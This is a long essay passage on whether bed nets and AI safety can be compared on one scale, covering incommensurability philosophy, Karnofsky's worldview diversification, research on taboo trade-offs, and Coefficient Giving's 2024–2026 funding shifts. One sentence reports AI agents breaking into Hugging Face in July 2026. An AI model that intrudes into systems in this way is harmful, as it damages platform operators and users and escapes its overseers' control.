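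Suppose a donor knows for certain that $10 million could either avert 2,500 deaths through a bed net campaign in Ituri or, if spent on AI safety, lower the risk of human extinction by one in a million. A donor who counts only expected lives will choose AI safety, which saves 8,000 in expectation. A donor who also cares about how much each person gains, or about whose need is most urgent, might find neither option better. Now suppose the net campaign would avert 2,501 deaths. If the options had been exactly equal, saving one more child would make the net campaign better, but the second donor would probably still find neither option better.

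A more ordinary explanation is that one option is better and the donor doesn't know which. Two walkers who can't tell which of two hills is higher still won't be able to tell after someone adds a stone to one of them, even though one hill is higher. In the real choice, where estimates for AI safety run from $150 to $33,000 per life, such ignorance could explain nearly all the hesitation. Fixing the figures, as the example does, removes ignorance about the facts, but the donor could still be ignorant about what matters morally.

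Other philosophers, including John Broome, explain such cases by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. "Better" may have borderline cases too, so that it is neither true nor false that the AI project is better than the nets.

Chang thinks Raz's argument overlooks a fourth possibility, that two options can be "on a par". Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative than the other, and it would be odd to call them exactly equal, but they can still be compared. To show this, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small change of a single kind can't make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with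 every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

For nets, the series could start with a campaign that averts one death for $10 million, which the donor considers clearly worse than the AI project. Adding averted deaths one at a time leads to the campaign that averts 2,500. If Chang is right, that campaign is also comparable with the AI project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* cites several objections to this argument. One worry is that it resembles the puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does.

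Parity would leave the donor with a rough scale. Perhaps the AI project is better than any campaign that averts fewer than 500 deaths, worse than any that averts more than 50,000, and on a par with everything in between. Cost-effectiveness estimates would then settle the extreme cases, but either choice would be reasonable across the wide middle. Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that choices are hard when the options are on a par. In her view, a rational choice requires some positive relation between the options, and parity is one, so the donor may choose either. If the options were incomparable, she thinks no choice between them could be objectively rational. Others hold that an option is permissible if it is not worse than the alternative, which would allow either choice even if the two were incomparable.

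Allowing either choice creates a problem. Suppose the donor commits the money to the campaign that averts 2,500 deaths, switches to the AI project, and then switches to a campaign that averts 2,400. Each switch is between options that are on a par, but the donor ends up averting 100 fewer deaths. Broome answers that people who have chosen should keep to the choice or disown it. Chang answers that committing to an option can itself create a reason to stay with it. Both answers suit a foundation, which would waste a good deal of money by changing causes every year.

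Elizabeth Anderson rejects the comparison for a different reason. On her account, to call something good is roughly to say that it makes sense to value it, and people value things in very different ways. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would normally ask what they owe their mother and their friend, rather than work out which is worth more. Anderson holds that where an overall comparison would serve no practical purpose, there is no truth about which good has more value.

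A donor might likewise feel compassion for a child with malaria and a sense of stewardship towards humanity's future, and ask what each requires. Chang replies that people sometimes have to compare the goods Anderson has in mind, and that two goods can be comparable without sharing any property. The first reply seems strong here, because a donor with one sum of money and two causes has a practical use for the comparison, so Anderson's own test counts in favour of making it. Thinking about duties might lead the donor to give something to both, but it is less help in allocating whatever money remains once those duties are met.

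### How the choice of unit reverses the answer

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and went on to run Open Philanthropy, compared bed nets with campaigns to free hens from cages. Nets could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns could spare 200 hens per dollar, and if each hen's life became 25% better for two years, that was equivalent to a year of hen life for one cent. Hardly anyone's values would make the two about equally cost-effective. Someone who values the two kinds of year equally must think the campaigns 10,000 times as cost-effective, and someone who values a human year 100 times as much must still favour them by a factor of 100. Someone who thinks hens don't matter must think the campaigns worthless.

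In a 2018 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky considered what would happen if the organisation scored every grant on a single metric. He called this the default approach and expected it to put nearly the whole budget behind one worldview, meaning a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. He expected nearly all the money to go to animals when the choice was between helping animals and helping people, and to the long-term future when the choice was between that and the present.

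On its own, this is a weak objection. If the metric is right, the funder should allocate money by it, and discomfort with the result is no evidence that the metric is wrong. Karnofsky therefore also argued that there may be no right metric.

His example has a 50% chance that a chicken matters 1% as much as a person and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Averaging gives each chicken a weight of 0.5%, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. But that average takes a human life as the fixed unit, and a chicken's life could be used instead. In the table below, a chicken has a millionth of a person's weight on the human-centric view, because a weight of zero would make a human life worth infinitely many chickens.

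| | Help 1,000 people | Help 300,000 chickens |
|---|---|---|
| Animal-inclusive view, in human lives | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Human-centric view, in human lives | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| Average, in human lives | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Animal-inclusive view, in chicken lives | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Human-centric view, in chicken lives | 1 billion | 300,000 |
| Average, in chicken lives | 500 million | 300,000 |

When the donor averages the two views in human lives, helping the chickens has 1.5 times the expected value of helping the people, but when the unit is chicken lives, helping the people has more than 1,600 times the expected value of helping the chickens. Each view ranks the two options the same way in both halves of the table, and the donor's uncertainty is the same in both. The result reverses because averaging in human lives assumes that a person matters equally on both views, while averaging in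 chicken lives assumes that a chicken does. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it. He called such views philosophically incommensurable, because there may be no rate at which to convert one view's units into the other's.

In the same calculation for nets and AI safety, the choice of unit reverses the ranking. Suppose $1 million spent on nets averts 240 deaths. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs, the same money spent on AI safety saves an expected 80 lives among people now alive and a million among people not yet born. Suppose also that a donor is split evenly between a long-termist view, on which future lives count fully, and a near-termist view, on which each counts a billionth as much as a present life. Measured in present lives, AI safety averages about 500,000 across the two views and nets average 240, so AI safety comes out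 ahead by about 2,000 to one. Measured in future lives, nets average 120 billion and AI safety 40 billion, which puts nets ahead by three to one.

This problem arises only when the donor is unsure about morality, so it affects just part of the dispute. Someone who is unsure whether AI has a 0.38% or a 3% chance of killing everyone can average the two, because a death is equally bad either way. Karnofsky likewise thought the default approach suited doubts about whether animals are conscious, because that is a question of fact. A donor who counts only people now alive can therefore put nets and AI safety on one scale without facing this problem.

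Karnofsky's other objection does affect that donor. Some people favour nets because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculative estimates. The default approach would assign that distrust a probability, put it into another speculative estimate and accept whatever radical conclusion came out. That assumes such estimates can be trusted, which is the point in dispute. Karnofsky called the two sides practically incommensurable because he knew of no method fair both to people who trust such calculations and to people who don't. Whether this rules out a common scale depends on how deep the distrust goes. Shrinking the estimates, as Karnofsky himself had proposed, answers a sceptic who only thinks that rough estimates tend to be too high. But no correction will satisfy a sceptic who won't act on such numbers even after they have been shrunk.

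### Dividing the money instead

Karnofsky's alternative was worldview diversification, which splits the budget into buckets, each with its own measure of success. Money from a near-termist bucket could then go to bed nets and money from a long-termist bucket to AI safety, without anyone having to rank the two grants against each other.

He admitted there is a serious case against splitting donations across causes. Investors diversify because losing everything would ruin them, but a donor who backs the wrong cause has only failed to do good. Someone who wants to do the most good on average should accept that risk and give only to the cause with the highest expected value.

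In 2016 he answered that returns diminish. He guessed that in fields such as AI safety, past a certain point, ten times the money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the rest, and a tenth of the budget does X good in an ordinary one. Putting everything into the best achieves 2 × 5X = 10X, while spreading the money evenly achieves 5X + 9X = 14X. But if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, concentrating the money does more good. The lowest estimate for AI safety, $150 per life, makes it 27 times as cost-effective as nets at $4,100. The argument also assumes a common unit, X, so it doesn't work for anyone who thinks there isn't one.

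Another argument in the same essay does not use the unit. People with different values might agree, before any of them knows who will become rich, that whoever does should put some money into each person's favourite cause. Under Karnofsky's guess about returns, the rich person would lose at most about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain a great deal.

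In Open Philanthropy's 2018 essay, Karnofsky added what he called the outlier principle. Suppose each dollar spent on cage-free campaigns does as much good as five years of human life, and the usual health charity provides one year for $500. Then a funder finds a treatment for a rare disease that would provide two million years for $1 million. The treatment is 1,000 times as good per dollar as the usual health grant but only 40% as good as the campaigns, so a funder following the default approach would turn it down. Karnofsky thought a funder with serious doubts about the value of chickens should pay for it. Many people will agree, though a funder confident in the chicken figure would give up the equivalent of three million years by paying for the treatment.

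A donor unsure which moral view is true could instead follow the most likely one and ignore the rest. Another option is to rescale the views so that each has the same spread between its options, one of several methods mentioned in Open Philanthropy's essay. If the only options are nets and AI safety, each view's preferred option then scores 1 and the other scores 0. A donor who puts 60% probability on the near-termist view would choose nets, however many future people there might be. Changing the unit no longer changes the answer, but this method treats the stakes as equal even when little is at stake on one view and almost everything is on the other.

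In a moral parliament, the donor imagines an assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible it is, and asks what they would agree to. Bargaining matters more than voting, because a simple majority vote would let a view with 51% of the seats decide everything. Without describing a full parliament, Karnofsky suggested treating worldviews as if they were people who could make deals. Under one such deal, long-termist causes might receive more money when the risk of collapse is high and less when it is low.

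Such a deal can benefit both sides. Suppose nets and AI safety each receive $5 million a year, and long-termists think a dollar of AI safety work does three times as much good in a dangerous year as in a calm one. The delegates could agree on this instead:

| | Nets | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Calm year | $8 million | $2 million |
| Dangerous year | $3 million | $7 million |

Over one year of each kind, nets receive $11 million instead of $10 million. By the long-termists' own measure, AI safety achieves 23 (2 + 3 × 7) instead of 20 (5 + 3 × 5). Both causes do better, and nobody has had to say how many nets a reduction in extinction risk is worth.

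### Where the comparison goes

However, the deal started from an equal split, which somebody had to choose. *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving's statement of its current position, says that worldviews are often incommensurable and rejects using the value of saving a life today as a common currency. The funder sets each worldview's share mainly by how credible that worldview seems, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard.

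Credibility is itself a common scale. A funder who gives one worldview 50% and another 10% has measured two very different outlooks in the same unit and weighted the first five times as heavily as the second. This is commensuration in Espeland and Stevens's sense, applied to worldviews rather than to bed nets and research grants. A defender could reply that a share needn't measure value, since two heirs can split an estate equally without working out how much each one's happiness is worth. That seems right for an equal split between parties with equal claims, but less so once a funder adjusts the shares for how plausible each worldview is and how much it could achieve.

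Even equal shares depend on how the funder counts worldviews. Karnofsky's two distinctions, between present and future and between people and animals, produce four worldviews, two of them long-termist. He thought those two would recommend much the same grants and could merge. If the funder splits the money equally among worldviews, long-termism gets half before the merger and a third after it. Shares based on probabilities avoid this particular problem, because the merged worldview's probability is the sum of the original two.

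Setting each worldview's share of the budget by its credibility makes budgets steadier. If a new paper multiplies the expected number of future people by a million, a single metric may move the entire budget, while shares based on credibility needn't change. The drawback is that they also needn't change when AI safety really does become ten times as effective. Karnofsky wanted to give more to worldviews with more at stake, but that requires some comparison of stakes. In his illustration, one worldview is 80% likely and the other 20%, but the less likely one offers opportunities 1,000 times as good if it is correct. It gets 20% of the budget if the funder uses credibility alone, and 99.6% if the funder multiplies credibility by stakes. Karnofsky expected to settle somewhere between such extremes, and acknowledged that philosophical incommensurability makes the stakes hard to judge. Neither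 method determines where between them to settle, so most of the budget depends on a separate judgement.

The philosopher Richard Chappell supports diversification but argues that the worldviews Open Philanthropy used do not justify what it funded. Global health was in the budget because of a worldview in which only people and the near term matter. Chappell doesn't think it is especially uncertain whether animals or future people matter. If a donor ignores the long-term future but counts animals, huge numbers of shrimp could take priority over poor families. The health budget therefore depends on a combination of beliefs that he thinks few people could defend.

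Chappell would define the buckets differently. One would fund work to reduce suffering, whoever or whatever suffers. The second would fund reliable ways of increasing what humanity can do. He puts global health there, since healthy children grow up to work, invent things and help others. The third would fund long shots with very high stakes, such as AI safety. The choice between bed nets and AI safety would then depend mainly on how far a donor trusts speculative estimates, which Chappell thinks is a more reasonable thing to be unsure about.

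A critic answered that this would change global health more than Chappell admitted. A funder who wanted to increase human capacity might favour people likely to contribute most, spend more on education, or try to raise birth rates instead of preventing infant deaths. Chappell replied that saving lives costs so much less in poor countries that saving them there would probably remain the better choice, and that preventing infant deaths is a cheap way to build capacity. Another commenter thought he had left out the most common reason for buying nets, that saving a person's life is valuable in itself.

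That commenter is probably right about donors' motives, but Chappell's criticism still applies to how a funder justifies its shares. Karnofsky had also proposed setting aside about 10% for "straightforward charity", mostly GiveWell's recommendations, and admitted he couldn't satisfactorily explain why. If a funder designs a bucket around grants it already wants to make, the bucket can't independently justify them. Coefficient Giving now describes its global health worldview by its emphasis on evidence, feedback and measurable gains. That is closer to Chappell's version than a worldview defined by leaving out animals and the future would be.

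### Anger at people who compare

Many people reject trade-offs between lives and money without relying on any theory of value. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react to such trade-offs. They define a sacred value as one a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other.

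Between 1991 and 1994, researchers recruited 127 students from American campus political groups and asked them about ordinary purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and about taboo trades, such as those in votes, body organs and adoption rights. On a seven-point scale of outrage, the taboo trades averaged 4.5 and the ordinary purchases 2.7. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo trades, and socialists objected more than other groups even to ordinary purchases.

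In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version he could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend the $1 million on other hospital needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other version he had one liver and two dying boys. The researchers also varied what he chose and how long he took. Average outrage was:

| Robert's choice | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
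|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spent the money on the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saved one boy instead of the other | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Readers thought worse of Robert for deliberating at length when the choice was between the boy and money, even if he saved the boy, but better of him when the choice was between the boy and another child. Those who had read about the money were also more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues interpret this as a way of reaffirming the threatened value, though they acknowledge that the story may simply have made the need for organs more obvious.

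These results show that some people refuse to compare because they are defending a moral boundary, not because the arithmetic is hard, but they don't establish that the boundary is in the right place. Better equipment and better doctors presumably save patients too, so Robert's choice may have been between Johnny and other patients left out of the story. Someone angry at him for considering the money might have been protecting something money can't replace, or might have overlooked those patients. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations, and they measured reactions to short stories, not what people would do with a real budget.

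People's views of which trade-offs are taboo can also change. People object less to a market in organs if they believe it will save lives and protect the poor from desperate sales. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic.

No one seems to have run such an experiment on nets and AI safety, but the findings suggest that reactions would depend heavily on whether people think AI safety work saves lives. A donor who takes extinction seriously sees lives on both sides, so the choice is tragic and deserves long thought. An observer who thinks the risk is fanciful sees the same donor weighing children's lives in Ituri against researchers' salaries, and judges the choice more harshly the longer the donor thinks about it.

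## Who gains authority over the money?

The hospital manager in Tetlock's story had one budget and made one choice. In the real comparison between nets and AI safety, researchers produce the figures, wealthy donors own the money, and charities adapt to both. Research on other kinds of quantification suggests two ways a common scale could shift authority among these groups. Experts can use it to win over people who distrust their judgement, and the organisations it scores can change themselves to score better.

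### Dam builders and law schools

Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that experts adopt strict rules mainly when they are distrusted and too weak to resist outside pressure. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and harbours. Railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects, and the corps responded with increasingly detailed rules for weighing costs against benefits. French state engineers, whose standing was more secure, also calculated costs and benefits but could rely more on their own expertise to defend a decision. Someone who follows a published rule is less open to charges of bias but has less freedom to decide.

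Porter wrote about public officials, so extending his argument to charity is an inference. An evaluator that asks strangers for money is in a position similar to the corps's. GiveWell raises money from tens of thousands of donors, most of whom have never met its staff, and it publishes its calculations. A grantmaker who spends one couple's fortune and has their confidence is more like the French engineers.

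For a 2007 article on how rankings affect the organisations being scored, Espeland and Sauder interviewed administrators and teachers at American law schools about the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. They identified two mechanisms behind reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because they are being measured. The first was commensuration itself. A single score made every school comparable with every other and turned small differences into visible gaps. The second was the self-fulfilling prophecy. A fall in rank put off strong applicants, which lowered the test scores that counted towards the next ranking.

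Schools moved money into scholarships for applicants with high scores. Careers staff spent time chasing graduates for employment figures, and some schools moved students with weaker scores into part-time programmes that the ranking formula left out. Interviews mostly show how people explain their own decisions, but admissions data from 1996 to 2003 also show that rank affected where students applied and which students the schools admitted.

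One formula, published every year, ranked all law schools. No such ranking covers both bed net campaigns and AI safety groups, so any reactivity between the two causes should be weaker. It should be strongest where a single evaluator's threshold decides who gets funded, as it does for many global health charities.

### What the budgets show

If funding depended on the estimated value of AI safety relative to bed nets, a funder's budget should change when that estimate does. Coefficient Giving is a natural test case because it funds both. In 2018, then called Open Philanthropy, it expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for long-term causes and about a tenth for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. It also planned at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, for practical reasons largely unrelated to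 any ranking of causes.

Early giving did not match those shares. In 2019, donors across effective altruism, of whom Open Philanthropy was by far the largest, gave about $185 million to global health (roughly 44% of the total) and about $116 million to long-term causes (roughly 28%). The plan covered one funder's capital over many years, so a single year of the whole movement's giving does not show that the funder had abandoned it.

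Later totals are harder to interpret. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined several funders' grant databases and at first found a steady decline in funding since 2022, with global health losing money to AI. Readers then pointed out missing sources, including perhaps half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and some of the post's conclusions were withdrawn. One reader compared 2022 with 2024, where the data were more complete, and found that funding had fallen by 9% for global health and 13% for long-term causes, which gives no sign of a shift from one to the other.

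In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported $87 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2024. The organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that total giving rose by over 50% in 2025 to more than $1 billion, which implies roughly $650 million in 2024. It also reports that grants for technical AI safety more than tripled. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), the organisation expected the $175 million to be a little over a tenth of its 2026 giving. Smith reported in September 2026, in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion that year.

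| Year | Total giving | GiveWell's recommendations | Technical AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $650 million | $87 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | About $100 million, the average under a three-year commitment | $157 million |
| 2026, as planned in December 2025 | About $1.6 billion | $175 million | – |
| 2026, as revised by September | About $2 billion | $1 billion | – |

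Until the end of 2025, GiveWell's share stayed close to the tenth that the 2018 plan had suggested. Then it rose to about half. If the whole $1 billion counts towards 2026, long-term causes must have received less than half of that year's giving, because the other $1 billion also had to cover farm animals, housing policy and the rest of global health. But the $1 billion is a commitment, and by 30 November, according to Reid, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 grants on GiveWell's recommendation in 2026, worth about $373 million. That is under a fifth of $2 billion, so long-term causes could still reach half.

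The last column covers only technical AI safety, but the organisation also has programmes on AI policy, biosecurity and training. The column therefore understates what long-term causes received, and the announcements don't give enough information to work out their full share.

### From $175 million to $4.5 billion

Coefficient Giving's commitment to GiveWell was $175 million in December 2025 and $1 billion in July 2026. On 30 November Coefficient Giving added $3.5 billion, of which $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over 2027 and 2028. The total for 2026 to 2028 is $4.5 billion. The $1.5 billion alone would be a tenth of Coefficient Giving's 2027 giving only if it gave away $15 billion that year.

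A common scale clearly influenced the first step, but that scale covered only global health. Coefficient Giving scores its health grants in its own unit, in which 1x is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. To compare these scores with GiveWell's, staff at the two organisations evaluated samples of each other's grants. In the 2025 comparison, they largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, for which Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. They disagreed about Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which pay for research or policy campaigns. Coefficient Giving's estimates for these were about three times as high as GiveWell's.

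Coefficient Giving gave both sets of researchers equal weight and raised its conversion rate, which it calls a "fudge factor", from 1.18 to 1.6. It also raised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health from 50% to 77%. That matters because it values health 25% more highly, relative to income, than GiveWell does. The two changes combine as follows:

(1.6 ÷ 1.18) × (1 + 0.25 × 0.77) ÷ (1 + 0.25 × 0.5) ≈ 1.44

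GiveWell's recommendations now looked 44% better on Coefficient Giving's scale, although the programmes themselves hadn't changed. Coefficient Giving cites the result as a strong reason for giving GiveWell more, but warns that the margin of error is substantial. This is the best-documented case of a conversion rate shifting money between the two organisations' portfolios. Adopting the new rate also gave outsiders some authority, because it meant conceding that they might be right to doubt Coefficient Giving's estimates of its own grants.

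The jump to $1 billion had other causes. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the most weight to an expected rise in future donations. If much more money is coming, the cheapest ways of saving lives will soon have funding, so a donor with cash should spend it now. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand before they can use larger sums. Coefficient Giving therefore lowered its minimum score for health grants from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, which is equivalent to buying a year of healthy life for $100.

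Coefficient Giving converts its minimum of 1,000x to about 4.5x on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's minimum was 6x, so its weakest acceptable grant was a third better than Coefficient Giving's. Moving money towards GiveWell until the two minimums meet would do more good with the same money, and Coefficient Giving presents this as the most important reason for choosing GiveWell in particular. The comparison does not include AI safety.

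Beliefs about AI did affect the decision in another way. Coefficient Giving expects that advanced AI, if managed safely, could make the world so much richer that health donations are needed less later. Someone who expects this soon has a reason to spend a fixed health budget faster. In the Pennsylvania student's calculator, a similar belief lowered the value of donations to health charities, but here it helped send them more money. Coefficient Giving calls it a secondary factor. Berger and Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, disagree about how soon such AI will arrive.

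Berger and Reid also disagree about whether to favour GiveWell for the sake of variety. Berger sees modest extra value in well-evidenced grants because they complement the organisation's riskier ones. Reid thinks comparing minimum scores already accounts for any advantage those grants have.

Reid's November announcement says more directly that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's wish to spend faster was the main driver of the increase, and that the economic arguments are Coefficient Giving's reasons for thinking that wish makes sense.

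On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dalva objected to the $1 billion because donations to AI safety, biosecurity and several other causes seemed likely to achieve much more over ten years. A ratio is meant to inform this kind of comparison. The replies did not dispute the ranking. One said the funder had far more than $1 billion and need not take the money from other causes, and another linked to a post in which Moskovitz said budgets were surging in every category. Dalva then became much less opposed.

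A funder that believed nets save a life for $4,100 and AI safety saves one for $1,250 would have sent the money to AI safety, whatever its total budget, unless that field could not absorb it. Coefficient Giving instead expanded both causes, as a funder with separate budgets would. It writes in its annual letter that it tries to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them, so it may still make some comparison between nets and AI in private.

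### Nets paid for with AI shares

In October 2026, Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving would donate to the foundation any shares it receives for investing in AI and biosecurity companies. Some important safety work happens inside companies, and investing in them is one way to support it. But a funder that owns part of an AI company has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. Because Coefficient Giving would give the shares away at once, neither it nor its main funder would keep such an interest by default.

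The pledge's stated purpose is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. The stated reasons don't include an estimate of lives saved per dollar, although the foundation's high ratings may well have influenced the choice of recipient. As a fixed rule, the pledge works much as Porter describes. Coefficient Giving gives up discretion over the shares, which gives critics less reason to suspect its motives. The foundation does not expect cash from the shares for some time, and nobody yet knows what they will be worth.

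### Estimates for health, judgement for AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the organization's staff working on long-term causes relied more on philosophy, while those working on near-term causes relied more on economics. In practice, she said, the near-term side used quantitative estimates far more. It had lists of hundreds of problems, such as air pollution in India, and calculated how many lives each dollar would improve. The long-term side had chosen fields in which perhaps ten people worked, and it spent most of its effort persuading capable people that the work was reasonable to do at all.

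The published record suggests that the contrast remains. The 2026 decisions on health refer to minimum scores, conversion rates and the share of benefits that come through health. For AI, the annual letter describes a spread of bets on work that seems good across many possible futures, and says the organisation has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It explains the tripling of technical safety grants by saying that better AI systems had made experiments more useful, so that the field now lacked money and people more than it lacked ideas. That is a judgement about tractability, but it does not come with a figure for risk removed per dollar. (Staff may use rough scores internally.)

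Cotra's explanation now fits the evidence less well than her description does. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025, and the MATS training programme, which it first funded with $250,000 in 2019, now accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. Funders can now choose among many candidates, but they have not published estimates like GiveWell's.

Porter's theory doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the same couple pays for most of the work on both sides. If staff calculated mainly to satisfy distrustful patrons, both teams should calculate about equally. A simpler explanation is that health researchers have far better data. Distrust may still explain why GiveWell, which relies on the public, describes its figures in much more detail than Coefficient Giving does.

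AI safety therefore depends more on the judgement of a few people. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide and expects them to direct over $1 billion a year before long. If their number stayed the same, each would control an average of $17 million to $33 million a year. Grantmakers also look for people to found new organisations, so they influence which organisations exist as well as which applicants get funded.

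A self-fulfilling prophecy like the one at the law schools could happen here. If a funder had judged AI safety hopeless in 2019, the field would have had fewer researchers and might then have looked hopeless. MATS began as a side project with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. Its growth is documented, but any estimate of how much would have happened without the early grants is a guess.

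### Who has the last word?

The 2018 essay proposed that interested staff would each enter their own values for the main uncertainties, discuss their differences and summarise the results with medians. The exercise would only inform the decision. According to Open Philanthropy, Tuna and Moskovitz, who give through the foundation Good Ventures, would make the final decision on how much went to each bucket.

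Other donors have since reduced the couple's role. These donors supplied about 15% of the funds that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and Stanford PACS (2026) quotes Tuna as saying that they supplied over $200 million in 2025. Berger writes that it has become less accurate to picture a single funder making decisions from the top, because these donors have their own causes and limits. The split between causes is therefore also a weaker guide to what the organisation's leaders would recommend, since a donor who will fund only work on lead poisoning adds to the health total whatever anyone thinks of AI.

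GiveWell's position is changing faster. It has been separate from Coefficient Giving since 2017, and GiveWell (2017) caps what Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures contribute to its running costs at 20%. No such cap seems to apply to the grants it recommends. In 2024 GiveWell raised $87 million from Open Philanthropy and $307 million from other sources, so Open Philanthropy gave about 22% of the total. If other donors gave the same amount in 2026, the $1 billion commitment would be about 77%. The effect is visible in GiveWell's grant totals, which *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports as $418 million for the whole of 2025 and over $400 million for the first half of 2026 alone.

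GiveWell is gaining discretion as well as money. In the past, Coefficient Giving usually made the grants that GiveWell recommended. In August 2026, for example, it paid $212 million of the $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell paid the rest (Coefficient Giving, 2026). The new $2 billion for malaria will go to GiveWell, which will make the grants itself.

Some of that money will pass through a partnership with the Global Fund called the Malaria Impact Accelerator, which Reid presents as a way to build channels that later donors can use. The partnership will concentrate on fewer countries than the Global Fund normally does, and will pay only for programmes that meet GiveWell's minimum score. A national malaria programme that wants this money must therefore meet a threshold set in California, using moral weights that partly reflect the views of GiveWell's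 donors. Governments might respond as law schools did and propose whatever scores well, but the partnership is too new for anyone to know.

In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included, partly to reduce groupthink. It is therefore offering to start or expand specialised health funds that other donors can join. In the short run, though, its commitments make GiveWell more dependent on it. A contributor to the forum discussion *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* suggested funding rival evaluators, such as the Happier Lives Institute, as another remedy. Competing evaluators would at least show which grants look good only under one organisation's weights.

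### Money from AI companies

The next large donors may be people who became rich by building AI. In Smith's article, the technology executive Nan Ransohoff estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger compares to four or five Gates Foundations, though it is still less than 10% of American giving.

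Anthropic went public in November 2026. A listing makes it easier for founders and staff to turn shares into donations, but it doesn't commit them to donate or to support any particular cause.

Coefficient Giving lists three unknowns behind the money it expects for global health: what the assets will be worth, how much of them will go to charity soon, and how much of that will go to health. Suppose the assets are worth the estimated $370 billion, donors spend a tenth of that each year, and a twentieth of what they spend goes to health. Health would gain $1.85 billion a year. If all three figures were half as large, it would gain about $230 million a year. The 2026 surge in health spending is partly a bet on this future money, which Coefficient Giving thinks is as likely to be far more than it expects as to be little or nothing.

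Smith names Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the new OpenAI Foundation as the likely main channels for this wealth. Berger of Coefficient Giving denies that it is an "Anthropic Foundation" and says nobody knows what Anthropic's donors will do, since they are many separate individuals. The two organisations' causes overlap. The OpenAI Foundation works on resilience to AI, and it hired a senior Coefficient Giving staff member to lead its work on using AI against disease.

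The arrangement creates a conflict of interest that would not show up in any estimate of lives saved. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for software developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the market value of those companies. The argument works better as a warning about the future than as a description of current funding, since most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away came from a fortune that began at Facebook. But a safety group that relies on AI shareholders would have less to spend if share prices fell, so it might hesitate to publish findings that could lower them.

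New donors are also the people a ratio between causes could influence most. Berger reports that nearly all the outside donors his staff worked with in 2024 already had well-defined interests, so few wanted advice on choosing a cause. He expects such advice to become much more valuable. A 30-year-old engineer with $50 million in shares and no settled views might well ask how bed nets compare with AI safety, and whoever answers would influence a sum larger than most charities will ever receive.

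### King-makers and their critics

The philosopher Alice Crary accuses evaluators of already holding this kind of power. Writing about groups that work for animals in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), she calls effective altruism's evaluators "king-makers". She says they raise up the organisations they consider effective and help to take money away from others, and that some groups distort their missions to fit the metrics. She adds that many advocates object but keep quiet for fear of offending funders.

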